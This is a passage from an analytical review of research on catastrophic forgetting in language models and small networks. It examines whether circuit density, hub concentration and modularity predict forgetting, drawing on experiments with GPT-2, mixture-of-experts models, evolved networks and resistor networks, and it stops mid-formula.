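Yao and colleagues also measured forgetting as a drop in accuracy. They trained GPT-2 Large on facts from AntiLeakBench, a collection of recently updated real-world knowledge, and then on the biographies. They tested it on 994 four-option questions and took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Accuracy fell from 92.2% after training on the facts to 40.0% after training on the biographies. Random guessing would score about 25%.

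The researchers then took the concepts that the model had answered correctly before the biographies and ranked them by the hub concentration of their circuits at that point. They divided the ranking into fifths and counted how many answers the model lost in each.

| Fifth | Concepts | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 173 | 67.6% |
| Q2 | 172 | 61.9% |
| Q3 | 172 | 58.4% |
| Q4 | 172 | 53.2% |
| Q5 | 173 | 50.9% |

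The loss falls steadily from Q1 to Q5. The difference between the two is 16.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 27), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Lucky guesses also make the difference look smaller than it is. If the model picks one of the four options at random whenever it has forgotten a fact, it still knew about 10% of the facts in Q1 and 32% of those in Q5.

This is the study's best evidence that structure before forgetting is related to what the model later gets wrong. But the paper doesn't specify whether Q1 contains the concepts with the lowest or the highest hub concentration, and the result's meaning depends on which it is.

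Statisticians normally number fifths from the lowest value, so Q1, which lost the most answers, would contain the concepts with the least concentrated hubs. That would contradict the paper's suggestion that circuits with dominant hubs are more vulnerable because later training can easily disturb those hubs. If Q1 has the highest values instead, the result supports that suggestion. The code is public, so rerunning the test may settle the order. Until the order is known, the result isn't evidence for or against the idea that hubs make knowledge fragile.

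If Q1 has the lowest values, the result still fits the idea that structure reflects strong learning. Suppose the right answer leads the best wrong option by 12 points for the velk and 4 points for the dorv, and Stage 2 reduces those leads by 10 and 6 points. The velk has lost more points, but the model still answers correctly for the velk and now gets the dorv wrong. Concepts with high hub concentration could therefore lose more points in the main experiment but fewer correct answers in this one, simply because they started further ahead.

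Separating these possibilities requires comparing concepts that had the same lead before stage 2. Repeating the test with density, which correlated more consistently with forgetting across the four models, would also help. The paper gives results by fifths only for hub concentration.

### A better analysis

The most direct way to separate structure from strong learning is to ask whether, among concepts with the same ℓ₁, those with denser circuits lose more. A partial correlation estimates this from all the concepts at once. Write *D* for density and *F* for forgetting degree:

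- partial correlation = (r(D,F) − r(D,ℓ₁) × r(F,ℓ₁)) / √((1 − r(D,ℓ₁)²)(1 − r(F,ℓ₁)²))

In the example where density reflects only ℓ₁, r(D,F) is 0.447, r(D,ℓ₁) is 0.5 and r(F,ℓ₁) is 0.894, so the numerator and the partial correlation are both zero. If r(D,ℓ₁) were 0.4 and the other two values stayed the same, the partial correlation would be 0.22, and density would provide information about forgetting beyond what ℓ₁ provides. The published correlation is compatible with both cases. Only the correlation between density and ℓ₁, which the paper doesn't report, can distinguish them. With 500 concepts, a partial correlation of more than about 0.09 would be statistically distinguishable from zero.

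This adjustment can introduce its own error, as Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023) show in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*. In their example, a professional and a beginner at darts both score 15 in one round. The professional had an unusually bad round and will probably do better in the next, while the beginner will probably score about the same. An analysis that adjusts for the first score will find that professionals improve more, although nobody's ability has changed.

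The same thing can happen in real data. A study of 563 adolescents and young adults found that those with larger vocabularies later improved more on a reasoning test. The standardised effect was 0.203 with an adjustment for the first reasoning score, but −0.022 when Sorjonen and colleagues removed the adjustment. They also ran the adjusted analysis backwards in time, which should reverse the sign of a real effect. The effect stayed positive at 0.085, although it was no longer significant.

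For concepts, this error would make dense circuits look protective. Suppose two concepts have the same ℓ₁, but one has a denser circuit. If density partly reflects how well the model has learned a concept, the score of the concept with the sparser circuit is more likely to be due to luck, so it would tend to fall further in stage 2. The unadjusted correlation is biased in the opposite direction, because coupling makes dense circuits look fragile. If dense circuits were still associated with larger losses after the adjustment, luck in ℓ₁ couldn't be the reason. If they were associated with smaller losses, the researchers would need a more reliable ℓ₁, such as an average over several prompt wordings and the last few checkpoints, before believing the result.

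A second improvement would be to measure losses as proportions. Psychologists have debated a similar question about human memory, as *Measuring forgetting* describes. Slamecka and McElree had people study lists of words and sentences either once or three times, then tested them immediately, after one day and after five days. Extra study raised the initial scores but hardly affected the rate of forgetting. Rivera-Lares, Logie and colleagues (2022) agree in *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, though they also cite a study in which more exposure slowed forgetting over shorter intervals.

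Loftus objected that such comparisons depend on the scale, and used radioactive decay as a model. If half of an 80-gram lump and half of a 20-gram lump decay in a year, the larger loses 40 grams and the smaller 10, but both decay at the same rate. Similarly, concepts that lose different numbers of points may be equally fragile.

For concepts, the share of the gain that survives is (ℓ₂ − ℓ₀)/(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀). This measure works poorly after a harsh stage 2. The velk's average score went from 5 to 18 and then to 2, so it kept −23% of its gain, and it makes little sense to rank concepts by how far below zero they are. Random error in ℓ₁ also still affects the result, because ℓ₁ is in the denominator. A better measure might be the number of stage 2 training steps a concept takes to lose half its gain. If all concepts decayed at the same rate, this half-life would be the same for strongly and weakly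 learned ones. A negative correlation between density and half-life would therefore be much better evidence of fragility than the present correlation between density and points lost.

Held-out prediction would show whether any of this is useful. Goldsmith and colleagues compared models of stroke recovery by fitting them to some of the patients, predicting the final scores of the others, and repeating this over 1,000 random splits. For concepts, the quantity to predict should be ℓ₂, or whether the model still gives the right answer, because predicting the loss would bring back the problem of coupling. The researchers could fit each of these models to 400 concepts and measure its typical error on the other 100:

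| Information used to predict ℓ₂ | What a smaller error than the row above would mean |
|---|---|
| None (the average ℓ₂ for every concept) | – |
| ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ | Scores before stage 2 help to forecast retention |
| The same, plus the kinds and number of facts and whether the concept is concrete | Some of the difference comes from the type of concept |
| The same, plus density | Circuit structure adds information of its own |

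The relevant comparison for circuits is between the last two rows. Researchers should choose the structural measure and threshold before looking at the results, because trying four measures at two thresholds gives eight chances to find an improvement by luck.

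## Why well-connected circuits might learn quickly and suffer interference

The correlation between density and forgetting may only reflect strong learning, but a circuit's connections could also affect learning and forgetting directly. In the January version of their paper, Yao and colleagues suggested that several routes to an answer reinforce the training signal, so the model learns the concept faster. They also suggested that a tightly connected circuit becomes entangled with other knowledge, so later training disturbs it more. This explanation depends on four premises:

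1. A denser circuit offers more connections that a training step can strengthen.
2. Strengthening more connections raises the right answer's score faster.
3. A denser circuit shares more of its connections with other knowledge.
4. Training on that other knowledge changes the shared connections in ways that lower the old answer's score.

### A linear example

Suppose the score of "run" after "velk" is the sum of *n* weights, which all start at zero, and training aims for a score of 20. If training minimises half the squared error, a step with learning rate η has these effects:

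- change in each weight = η × (20 − score)
- change in the score = n × η × (20 − score)

With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step adds 0.2 to each weight. A concept with 10 weights gains 2 points, and one with 20 weights gains 4.

The model then trains for one step on other material, which lowers each weight the velk shares with that material by 0.1. The velk's score falls by 0.1 times the number of shared weights.

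| | 10 weights, half shared | 20 weights, half shared | 20 weights, 70% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Shared weights | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| Points lost | 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Share of the gain lost | 25% | 25% | 35% |

When half of each concept's weights are shared, doubling the number of weights doubles both the gain and the loss. The concept with 20 weights would have higher learning and forgetting degrees, as in the study's correlations, but both concepts would lose a quarter of what they gained. The better-connected concept loses a larger proportion of its gain only if it also shares a larger fraction of its weights, as in the last column.

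If training instead continues until both scores are close to 20, the gains are nearly equal, so a loss of 1 point is about 5% of the gain and a loss of 0.5 points is about 2.5%. But then the number of weights would not predict how much a concept gains, whereas density correlated with gains in all four models.

The velk's loss also depends on the circuit for the later material. If that circuit's answer has to fall by 10 points and depends on 50 weights, each weight must fall by 0.2. With 100 weights, each needs to fall by only 0.1. Doubling the connections in every circuit would therefore double the number of shared weights and halve the change in each, leaving the velk's loss the same.

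Sharing weights can also help. If training on the later material has to raise the answer's score, it raises the shared weights, and the velk's score rises too.

### Overlapping representations

A shared weight in the linear example contributes equally to both answers. In a transformer, a weight's effect depends on the numbers that it multiplies, which differ from one concept to another. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, include this in a formula for how learning one fact affects another. They treat the model's memory as a matrix that turns the representation of a subject, *k*, into scores for possible answers. If the model takes a training step on a new fact about subject *j*, the score of answer *y* for an old subject *h* changes by approximately:

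- change = η × [u_y · (u_new − ū)] × (k_j · k_h)

Here u_y and u_new represent answer *y* and the new answer in the model's output layer, and ū is the average over all answers, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The bracketed part depends only on the new fact and answer *y*. The last part, the overlap, measures how similarly the model represents the two subjects. If the overlap is 0.7 instead of 0.1, the same step has seven times the effect.

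Kaplan and colleagues tested the role of overlap by teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model which country each of 10,000 invented places is in. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, and two other sets were in between. The researchers then measured how much the model's accuracy on facts it already knew fell.

| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities before training | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
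|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Real pieces, two replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Real pieces, one replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Real pieces only | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million invented places, the fall was 39 points when the names were made of real pieces and at most 4 points when they were random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases.

This is good evidence for part of the fourth premise, that training on overlapping material harms old knowledge, because the researchers controlled the overlap themselves. However, they controlled the overlap between the model's representations of places, not between its circuits. All the questions about the invented places ask for a country, so the model probably uses mostly the same components to answer them. If so, circuit overlap would be similar for all four kinds of name, even though forgetting differed by a factor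 of five.

The same theory predicts that the model is less likely to forget an old answer that starts far ahead of its competitors.

### The feature-reader model

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens inside a layer during interference. It assumes that a layer represents each feature, such as the colour yellow, by a feature vector φ. The stronger the feature is in an input, the more of φ the layer adds to its output. Later layers recover the feature by measuring that output along a particular direction, called a readout.

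New training can make a feature harder to read in three ways:

- Overlap: the vector rotates towards another feature's vector, so later layers confuse the two.
- Fading: the vector becomes shorter, so the feature is weaker compared with those it overlaps with.
- Readout misalignment: the vector changes, but the later layers still read it in the old way.

Overlap and fading reduce the feature's allocated capacity, which measures how cleanly a layer represents it:

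- Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / sum over all features *j* of (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

A feature whose vector is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees each have a capacity of 0.8. If the first shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5 and the second's rises to 0.94. Later layers can't recover lost capacity, but retraining the readouts can correct a misalignment if capacity is intact.

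To find out when training causes this damage, Masip and colleagues reduce a network to its feature vectors and a probe *w*, which reads the features and combines them into a prediction:

- prediction = w · (f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + …)

The number fᵢ is the strength of feature *i* in the input. After learning task A, the model trains on task B with a new probe. The average change in a feature vector at each step is:

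- change in φᵢ = −η × [(sum over *j* of γⱼsᵢⱼ) − βᵢ] × w

Here, γⱼ = w · φⱼ measures how much the probe relies on feature *j*, sᵢⱼ is the average product of fᵢ and fⱼ in task B, and βᵢ is the average product of fᵢ and the right answer. The expression in square brackets simplifies to the average of (prediction − right answer) × fᵢ. A feature vector therefore changes when the feature is present and the prediction is wrong, and it always moves along the direction of the probe.

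In the best case, the two tasks have no features in common. A feature from task A is then absent throughout task B, so its vector doesn't change unless training uses weight decay. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step, which can make unused features fade.

The worst case in the formal analysis is when the same features are active in both tasks but indicate opposite answers. Features that are present in task B but irrelevant to it are also at risk, because training on task B does nothing to keep them easy to read.

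With several probes, the update is the sum of each probe's update. A feature that is irrelevant to task B need not affect the task's predictions if the feature's vector is perpendicular to every probe. In a layer with 20 dimensions, five probes leave at least 15 dimensions for such vectors, but 20 probes may leave none.

This is the model's closest equivalent to a densely connected circuit, in which many components read the same output. But the probes that cause the damage belong to the new task, and the equation doesn't include the number of connections the old task used. The model therefore explains why shared features are vulnerable, but not directly why an old concept with a denser circuit would be more vulnerable.

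### Tests on a toy model and an image model

Masip and colleagues tested these predictions on a toy model that represented 80 features in 20 dimensions and learned five tasks in turn. When all the tasks activated the same features but relied on different ones, the model forgot more than when each task had its own features. The shared features overlapped more and faded. Adding probes or layers made the damage worse, and the added layers caused some forgetting even when the tasks had separate features.

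The researchers also varied the role of the shared features. On a scale from 0 (no forgetting) to 1 (complete forgetting), forgetting was 0.33 when the features had opposite roles in different tasks, 0.36 when their roles were unrelated and 0.21 when they had the same role. In the last case, nearly all the information was still there, but the feature vectors had grown longer as new tasks reinforced them, so the old probes misread them. The right answer's score can likewise fall while the model still represents the fact well.

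They then trained a small vision transformer on five image tasks in turn, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of object, such as dogs and trucks. They tracked its features with a crosscoder, which estimates a common set of features across several versions of a model. When each task had its own output layer, the important features faded but didn't overlap much more than before. Rebuilding the output layer to match the changed features restored accuracy only on the first task, so a mismatch between the two wasn't the main problem on the others.

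When the tasks all shared one output layer, overlap increased more and fading was less severe. This setup is closer to that of a language model, which uses one output layer for all possible next tokens. The results are preliminary because the image model is small and crosscoders identify features only approximately.

A shared output layer is another source of forgetting. Training on task B pushes down the scores of task A's answers, because they are always wrong in task B. Cross-entropy, the loss that language models normally use, pushes each answer's score down in proportion to the probability the model gives it. This may have happened in stage 2 of the concept experiment, because "run" is rarely the right next word in a biography. It could lower the scores of many concepts' answers, regardless of how dense their circuits are.

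### Training related concepts together

Yao and colleagues studied interference between concepts by varying which ones a language model learned together. They used a separate model, which represents words as numbers, to rank other concepts by similarity to a target concept. They then trained the language model on the target together with the 100 most similar concepts, 100 from the middle of the ranking, or the 100 least similar. The table shows the average probability that the language model gave the right answers about the target.

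| Model | Most related | Moderately related | Least related |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 57.5% | 67.2% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 80.7% | 82.8% | 88.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 85.1% | 85.8% | 86.7% |

Related concepts might interfere just because their facts use the same words. In GPT-2 Large's most related groups, the other concepts' answers covered 19.3% of the target's answers, compared with 0.3% in the least related groups. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 100 target concepts, each trained alongside 75 others. They removed all answer words that these concepts shared with the target and kept the same mix of relations in every group.

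The average probability of targets was still 11.6 percentage points lower when they were trained with closely related concepts than with weakly related ones. The effect appeared in 79% of targets. When the researchers allowed related concepts to share answers with the target, its probability rose by 2.2 points.

Yao and colleagues calculate that relatedness accounts for about 60% of the original 18.5-point gap. The remaining 40% may have arisen because the second experiment used smaller groups and restricted which related concepts could be in them. Shared answers are probably not the reason, because they helped slightly.

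The differences in LLaMA-3.1-8B were small because the model learned nearly everything well. The researchers reran its test with only the 20 most related, 20 moderately related or 20 least related concepts, repeating sentences to keep the amount of training text constant. The same ordering appeared clearly, with a gap that opened early, was widest in the middle of training and narrowed as all the scores approached their maximum. In this model, interference mainly slowed learning rather than limiting what it eventually learned.

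Research on model size offers a possible explanation. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found less interference between tasks in larger models. Once a large model has learned common tasks well, its small errors on them cause only small updates, which leave rarer knowledge intact. In one experiment with simplified networks, the researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time. Narrow networks forgot what they had learned before the task returned, while wide ones kept more of it and built on it.

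The co-training experiment supports the idea that related material competes during learning. It doesn't explain the heavy forgetting in stage 2 of the main experiment, because the biographies had little to do with any of the concepts. The model also kept practising the target during co-training, whereas it never saw the old concepts in stage 2.

### Overlap between circuits

Yao and colleagues also measured the overlap (Jaccard similarity) between the target's circuit and those of the concepts trained alongside it. The values clustered around a moderate level for closely related concepts and were lower and more spread out for the other groups. The researchers infer that related concepts compete for the same connections.

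The wording of the prompts probably doesn't explain this difference, because the mix of relations was almost the same in all groups. But the researchers observed the overlap and didn't change it. Related concepts may also have similar representations, and the experiment with invented place names suggests that this could cause interference even between circuits that overlap no more than others. Comparing pairs of concepts that are equally related but differ in circuit overlap would help separate the two explanations.

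Two tasks whose circuits overlap heavily may still use the shared components differently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used EAP-IG, the method that also produced the concept circuits, to compare circuits of whole components in Google's Gemma-2 models. Overlap between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean logic and for working out who receives an object were identical. Between circuits of individual neurons, overlap never exceeded 0.12. Concept circuits also consist of whole components, so two concepts may share an edge but rely on different neurons at either end of it.

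In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that shared parts cause forgetting. They trained four models on sentiment classification, question answering or translation, then tested them on a different kind of task. Across 24 combinations of training and test data, all four models tended to lose more performance when the parts most important to the two tasks overlapped more.

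The researchers then froze the components that two tasks shared and trained only the rest of the model. This recovered part of the lost performance on the second task, which suggests that changes to the shared components had caused some of the loss. Freezing any component limits how much a model can change, so the most informative comparison is with freezing the same number of unshared components.

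However, similar overlap can accompany very different outcomes, as these three results from LLaMA-3.2-1B illustrate:

| Training data | Test data | Overlap | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | Tatoeba (translation) | 34.25% | −99% |
| KDE4 (translation) | SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 34.5% | −13.8% |
| CoQA (question answering) | SQuAD (question answering) | 31.75% | +312% |

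When both datasets involved the same kind of task, performance on the second improved in 23 of 24 cases, though part of this gain may come from learning the answer format. The results still fit the feature-reader model, in which the effect of sharing depends on whether the two tasks require the same thing from the shared parts. They support the fourth premise only for tasks whose requirements conflict.

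### Transfer between kinds of facts

Sharing can help concepts too. Yao and colleagues trained a model on one of FICO's five kinds of facts and then on another, and compared it with a model that first trained on biographies for the same number of steps. If the average logit of the right answers is L₁ with the related first stage and L₀ with the biographies:

- transfer = (L₁ − L₀) / |L₀|

If L₁ is 12 and L₀ is 10, transfer is 20%. In the January version, learning categories first improved later learning of similarity and contrast by 63.74%. Learning properties and uses first also helped considerably with categories and similarity, but transfer in the opposite directions was much weaker.

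The percentages are hard to interpret because adding 10 to every logit would reduce the transfer in the example from 20% to 10% without changing any probability. Positive transfer could also have two causes, since the comparison is with biographies: the earlier facts may have helped, or the biographies may have made later learning harder. Training a third model without the first stage would separate these effects.

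In the revised version, transfer across the 20 ordered pairs had a strong correlation of −0.76 with circuit convergence, which concerns how circuits settle during training. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.90 to −0.48, but the true uncertainty is larger because each kind of fact occurs in eight of the 20 pairs. The correlation may be negative because a circuit needs less reorganising after a useful first stage. However, the researchers only measured convergence and didn't control it, as with the overlap between circuits, so an easy second stage could produce both high transfer and quick settling.

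These results make it less likely that entanglement with other knowledge is always harmful. A trainer who wants to order or group material by circuit overlap couldn't tell from the overlap alone whether two kinds of material help or hinder each other.

### Whether denser circuits share more

None of these experiments compares concepts with dense and sparse circuits while holding other things equal, so the third premise is still untested. It may be false, because a compact circuit can be dense but have few connections in total. For example, a circuit with 36 of the 45 possible connections between 10 components has a density of 0.8, while one with 76 of the 190 possible connections between 20 components has a density of 0.4. If later material uses a quarter of the connections in each, it affects 9 in the denser circuit and 19 in the sparser one.

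The denser circuit could still share more if its few components were ones the model uses for almost everything. To check, researchers could extract circuits for questions about the biographies and calculate what fraction of each concept's connections these circuits also use. If this fraction rises with density, and concepts with a higher fraction lose more than concepts that had the same score after stage 1, the results would directly support the third premise.

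The first two premises also need a test. Researchers could take concepts with equal scores early in stage 1, train a separate copy of the model on each for one step, and compare the gains. If denser circuits help learning, their concepts should gain more from that step. A more direct test would let training change only a random half of a circuit's connections. In the linear example, this would halve the gain from the first step. If the gain hardly changed in a real model, the number of connections available to training probably wouldn't explain why some concepts are easier to learn.

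## Whether modularity protects what was learned

If dense circuits are easily damaged because they share connections with other knowledge, modular circuits might be safer. Yao and colleagues drew this conclusion in the January 2026 version of their paper. In the introduction, they presented a trade-off between redundancy and modularity as a finding, but in the results they said only that more modular circuits may limit forgetting better. In the revised version, they no longer mention modularity and link learning and forgetting only to centralised and redundant circuits.

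Neither version reports a measure of modularity, and density is a poor substitute, since two graphs of equal density can differ nearly threefold in the modularity score *Q*. Even if sparse circuits did tend to be modular, it wouldn't follow that modular circuits forget less. If D is density, F is forgetting degree and Q is modularity, the correlation between modularity and forgetting must lie within these limits:

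- r(Q,F) = r(D,Q) × r(D,F) ± √((1 − r(D,Q)²)(1 − r(D,F)²))

In GPT-2 Large, r(D,F) is 0.46. If r(D,Q) were −0.6, the correlation between modularity and forgetting, r(Q,F), could be anywhere from −0.99 to 0.43, so the claim about modularity needs separate evidence.

### Modular inside, or separate from other circuits

"Modular" can mean that a single circuit divides into loosely connected groups, or that the circuits for different concepts share few parts. The argument from interference gives a reason to expect protection only from the second kind of modularity, because later training does its damage through shared parts.

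Suppose the velk's circuit consists of two clusters of ten connections each, with one connection between them, and the model uses all 21 for the biographies in stage 2. The dorv's circuit also has 21 connections but no clusters, and the model uses only three of them for the biographies. The velk's circuit is more modular, but later training can disturb all of its connections and only three of the dorv's.

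Clusters could still help if the biographies used only one of them, because training would then leave the other cluster's ten connections unchanged. If what a velk can do depends on one cluster and where it lives depends on the other, half of that knowledge would survive. But if every answer needs both clusters, damaging either one is enough to lose every answer.

Comparing circuits by their edges can also make them look more separate than they are. In a transformer, the components have weights, but the edges between them don't. The velk's circuit might use an attention head's edge to the output, while the biographies use the same head's edge to a later MLP. The two circuits could then share no edges and have a Jaccard similarity of zero, yet training on the biographies would change the head's weights and could alter what it contributes to the velk's answers. A better measure would compare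 the components that two circuits use, or the neurons within them.

### Surviving deletion and surviving training

A network can be robust to losing parts but not to further training. Some language models have backup components that take over when researchers delete the component that normally does a job, which is called self-repair. These backups may not protect against further training, because training can change them too. Suppose the score for "run" is the higher of the values from two routes, and both give 20. Deleting one route leaves the score at 20. But if "run" is usually wrong in the later training text, training may lower both values by, say, 15, which reduces the score to 5.

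Modularity can likewise make a model robust to deletion, as *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) showed with a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model replaces the MLP in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Normally the router chooses separately for every token, and the experts tend to specialise in things like prepositions or punctuation. During EMO's training, the router had to choose from the same pool of experts for all the tokens in a document. Groups of experts came to specialise in subjects such as health or politics, although nobody had labelled the documents by subject.

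The researchers then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject and tested the model on questions about that subject. With 25% of the experts, EMO's score fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for a standard model of the same design. With 12.5%, EMO's score fell by about 3 points and the standard model's by about 15.

This is good evidence that EMO had separated its subjects, but it isn't a test of forgetting, because the remaining experts kept their weights. Further training could still damage the attention heads, which all subjects share. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained 32 of the 128 experts separately and put them back. The full model improved, but it didn't perform as well as the 32 experts alone. Testing the full model on other subjects before and after the retrained experts are put back would show whether the separation also protects knowledge.

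### Networks that evolved to be modular

The best-known direct test is by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*. They evolved small networks that had to learn which foods were safe. Summer had four foods and winter had four others, with two nutritious and two poisonous in each season. The poisonous foods changed from one lifetime to the next, so each network had to learn them afresh. The seasons lasted five days each and alternated for three years. A network that remembered the summer foods through the winter could eat correctly as soon as summer returned.

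In one version of the experiment, evolution selected networks for performance alone. In the other, it also favoured networks with fewer connections, a pressure that earlier work had found to produce modularity. Each version ran 100 times for 20,000 generations. The table gives the medians for the best networks. A network that eats everything or nothing scores 0.5, and one that performs perfectly scores 1.

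| | Performance only | Performance and few connections |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity *Q* | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Number of connections | 82 | 35.5 |
| Performance | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Performance when forced to forget between seasons | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The last row comes from a control experiment. At the end of every season, the researchers reset the connections that learning had changed, so no network could carry knowledge over. The sparser networks lost their advantage, which suggests that it had come from retaining old knowledge.

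The sparser networks also learned new foods faster, so there was no trade-off between learning and memory. The two groups forgot a similar number of food sets, but the sparser networks had learned more, so they forgot a smaller percentage of what they had learned.

However, the experiment can't show that modularity caused the benefit, because the number of connections fell by more than half while *Q* rose by a quarter. Performance correlated with both sparsity and modularity across the 200 best networks, and the reported significance levels imply correlations of about 0.54 for sparsity and 0.30 for modularity. Ellefsen and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity itself may have reduced forgetting.

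Two features of the set-up also made separation easy. Summer and winter foods had their own input neurons, so a network could keep the seasons separate starting in the first layer. The networks could also switch learning on and off in particular connections, which ordinary language model training doesn't do. Without this ability, neither group did well (0.70 and 0.72).

Later work on similar networks measured modularity only among the connections a network used, which is closer to measuring the modularity of a circuit. *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks* (2017) reports that networks with highly modular cores forgot little or nothing. Most of these networks had a mechanism that spread a learning signal to nearby neurons, but a few modular networks without it also remembered well. This makes it less likely that the mechanism alone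 was responsible for the retention, but the evidence is still correlational.

### When a network reuses old parts

A network with room for two tasks doesn't necessarily use separate units for them. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) studied this in a network with two hidden units that learned two tasks in turn. Each task needed only one unit and had its own output weights, so the network could learn both without forgetting anything.

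After the first task, one unit did nearly all the work and the other was almost inactive. What happened next depended on how similar the second task was:

- If the tasks were nearly identical, the network reused the first unit. This did little harm, because the unit hardly needed to change.
- If they were unrelated, it used the spare unit and left the first almost untouched.
- If they were moderately similar, it adjusted the first unit and also used the spare one. This caused the most forgetting, because the first unit moved away from what the old task needed.

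The same pattern appeared in a network that learned to classify pictures of clothing. As the tasks became more similar, the units that mattered for the first task became more important for the second, but forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity.

The relationship between circuit overlap and forgetting therefore need not be linear. How separate the old circuit is also depends on the new task, since the same unit was safe from one new task but at risk from another.

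Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, imposed the separation themselves. Their networks learned where six plants belonged on a dial in summer and in winter, with a fixed angle between the two positions. They then learned the positions of six new plants with the same angle, a slightly different one or a very different one, and finally returned to the first set. Some networks used a single group of neurons for both sets of plants, while others had a separate group for each set and shared only the output layer.

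The divided network showed little interference in any condition. In the undivided network, interference was greatest when the new angle was slightly different, which fits the result about moderately similar tasks. But this interference occurred mainly when the network started with very small weights, which led it to represent the plants along only a few independent directions. With larger initial weights, it used many more directions, and the two designs performed about equally well.

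Separation may thus matter only when tasks compete for space. It is therefore risky to infer from small networks how much modularity would help a large language model, which has far more room but also far more to store.

### Resistor networks with equal numbers of connections

An ideal test would change a network's layout while keeping its density constant. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (Ibrahim, 2026) comes close to this with simulated electrical circuits, each with 80 nodes and about 240 resistors. The inputs are voltages at two nodes, and the output is the voltage at a third. Training adjusts how easily current flows through each resistor.

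In task A, the output should be 1 when the inputs are 1 and 0, and 0 when they are 0 and 1. Task B reverses the answers. Forgetting is the rise in the loss on task A during training on task B. Ibrahim compared four layouts:

- **Random:** any two nodes are equally likely to be connected.
- **Small-world:** nodes connect to their neighbours on a ring, with some long-distance links.
- **Scale-free:** a few hubs have many connections.
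- **Random geometric:** nodes lie at random points in space and connect to those nearby.

A separate experiment trained random networks of the same size for different numbers of steps. Putting the two sets of results together is revealing:

| Layout | Training steps per task | Forgetting | Final loss on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 500 | 0.228 | 0.229 |
| Random | 300 | 0.242 | 0.204 |
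| Random geometric | 500 | 0.344 | 0.173 |
| Random | 500 | 0.391 | 0.110 |
| Small-world | 500 | 0.529 | 0.062 |
| Random | 1,000 | 0.578 | 0.055 |

The scale-free networks forgot least but also learned task B worst, and their results resemble those of random networks trained for only 300 steps. The small-world networks learned task B best and forgot most, rather like random networks trained for 1,000 steps. The layouts may therefore differ mainly in how quickly they learn. Ibrahim warns against interpreting low forgetting without checking how well the network learned the new task.

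Ibrahim reports clustering (how often two neighbours of a node are connected to each other) but not modularity. Random geometric and small-world networks are usually more modular than random ones because most of their connections are local. If that holds here, modularity had no consistent effect on forgetting at nearly constant density, since one of the two modular layouts forgot less than the random networks and the other forgot more.

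But this is weak evidence against the modularity claim, because the tasks require opposite answers to the same inputs. A network that learns task B perfectly must get task A wrong, whatever its layout. Separate modules could help only if the tasks were compatible, as the facts about velks and the biographies are.

The results are mixed on whether hubs make a circuit vulnerable. Training seems to have the largest effect on the resistors that carry the most current. In random networks, the current a resistor carried for task A had a correlation of 0.89 with how much it changed during task B, and the top 10% of resistors accounted for 77% of the total change. But the layout with the strongest hubs forgot least, if only because it had learned less of task B.

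### Experts in language models

Mixture-of-experts models offer a test closer to continual pre-training, because each token's training signal reaches only some of the experts. Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, compared three models that had reached a similar loss in their original training:

- a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token;
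- a standard mixture-of-experts model;
- NESTOR, which also divides its attention heads into groups and sends each token to only some of the groups in most layers.

Each model was trained separately on books, mathematics, code and German, using half a billion tokens of each. The dense model and NESTOR both had an average improvement on the new material within 1% of the standard expert model's. Forgetting, measured by the rise in loss on the original kind of text, was 21% higher in the dense model than in the standard expert model, and 3% lower in NESTOR.

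Dividing the model into experts seems to help somewhat, and dividing the attention heads too adds little. But the dense model used about twice as many weights per token as the others, so separation may not explain the whole difference. Replaying the original text had a much larger effect. When it made up a quarter of the training tokens, forgetting fell by about 70% in all three models, while the improvement shrank by about 6%. The dense model with replay forgot only about a third as much as the standard expert model without replay.

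Experts may protect less than their separation suggests because the router sends many different kinds of token to the same one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, trained a small expert-based model on eight tasks in turn and found that performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 11.2 percentage points, although the model spread its work evenly across the experts. They blame the attention heads, whose outputs the model merges before the router sees them. To measure how mixed an expert's work is, they classify its tokens by features such as subject and position in the text, and calculate an effective number of kinds:

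- N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

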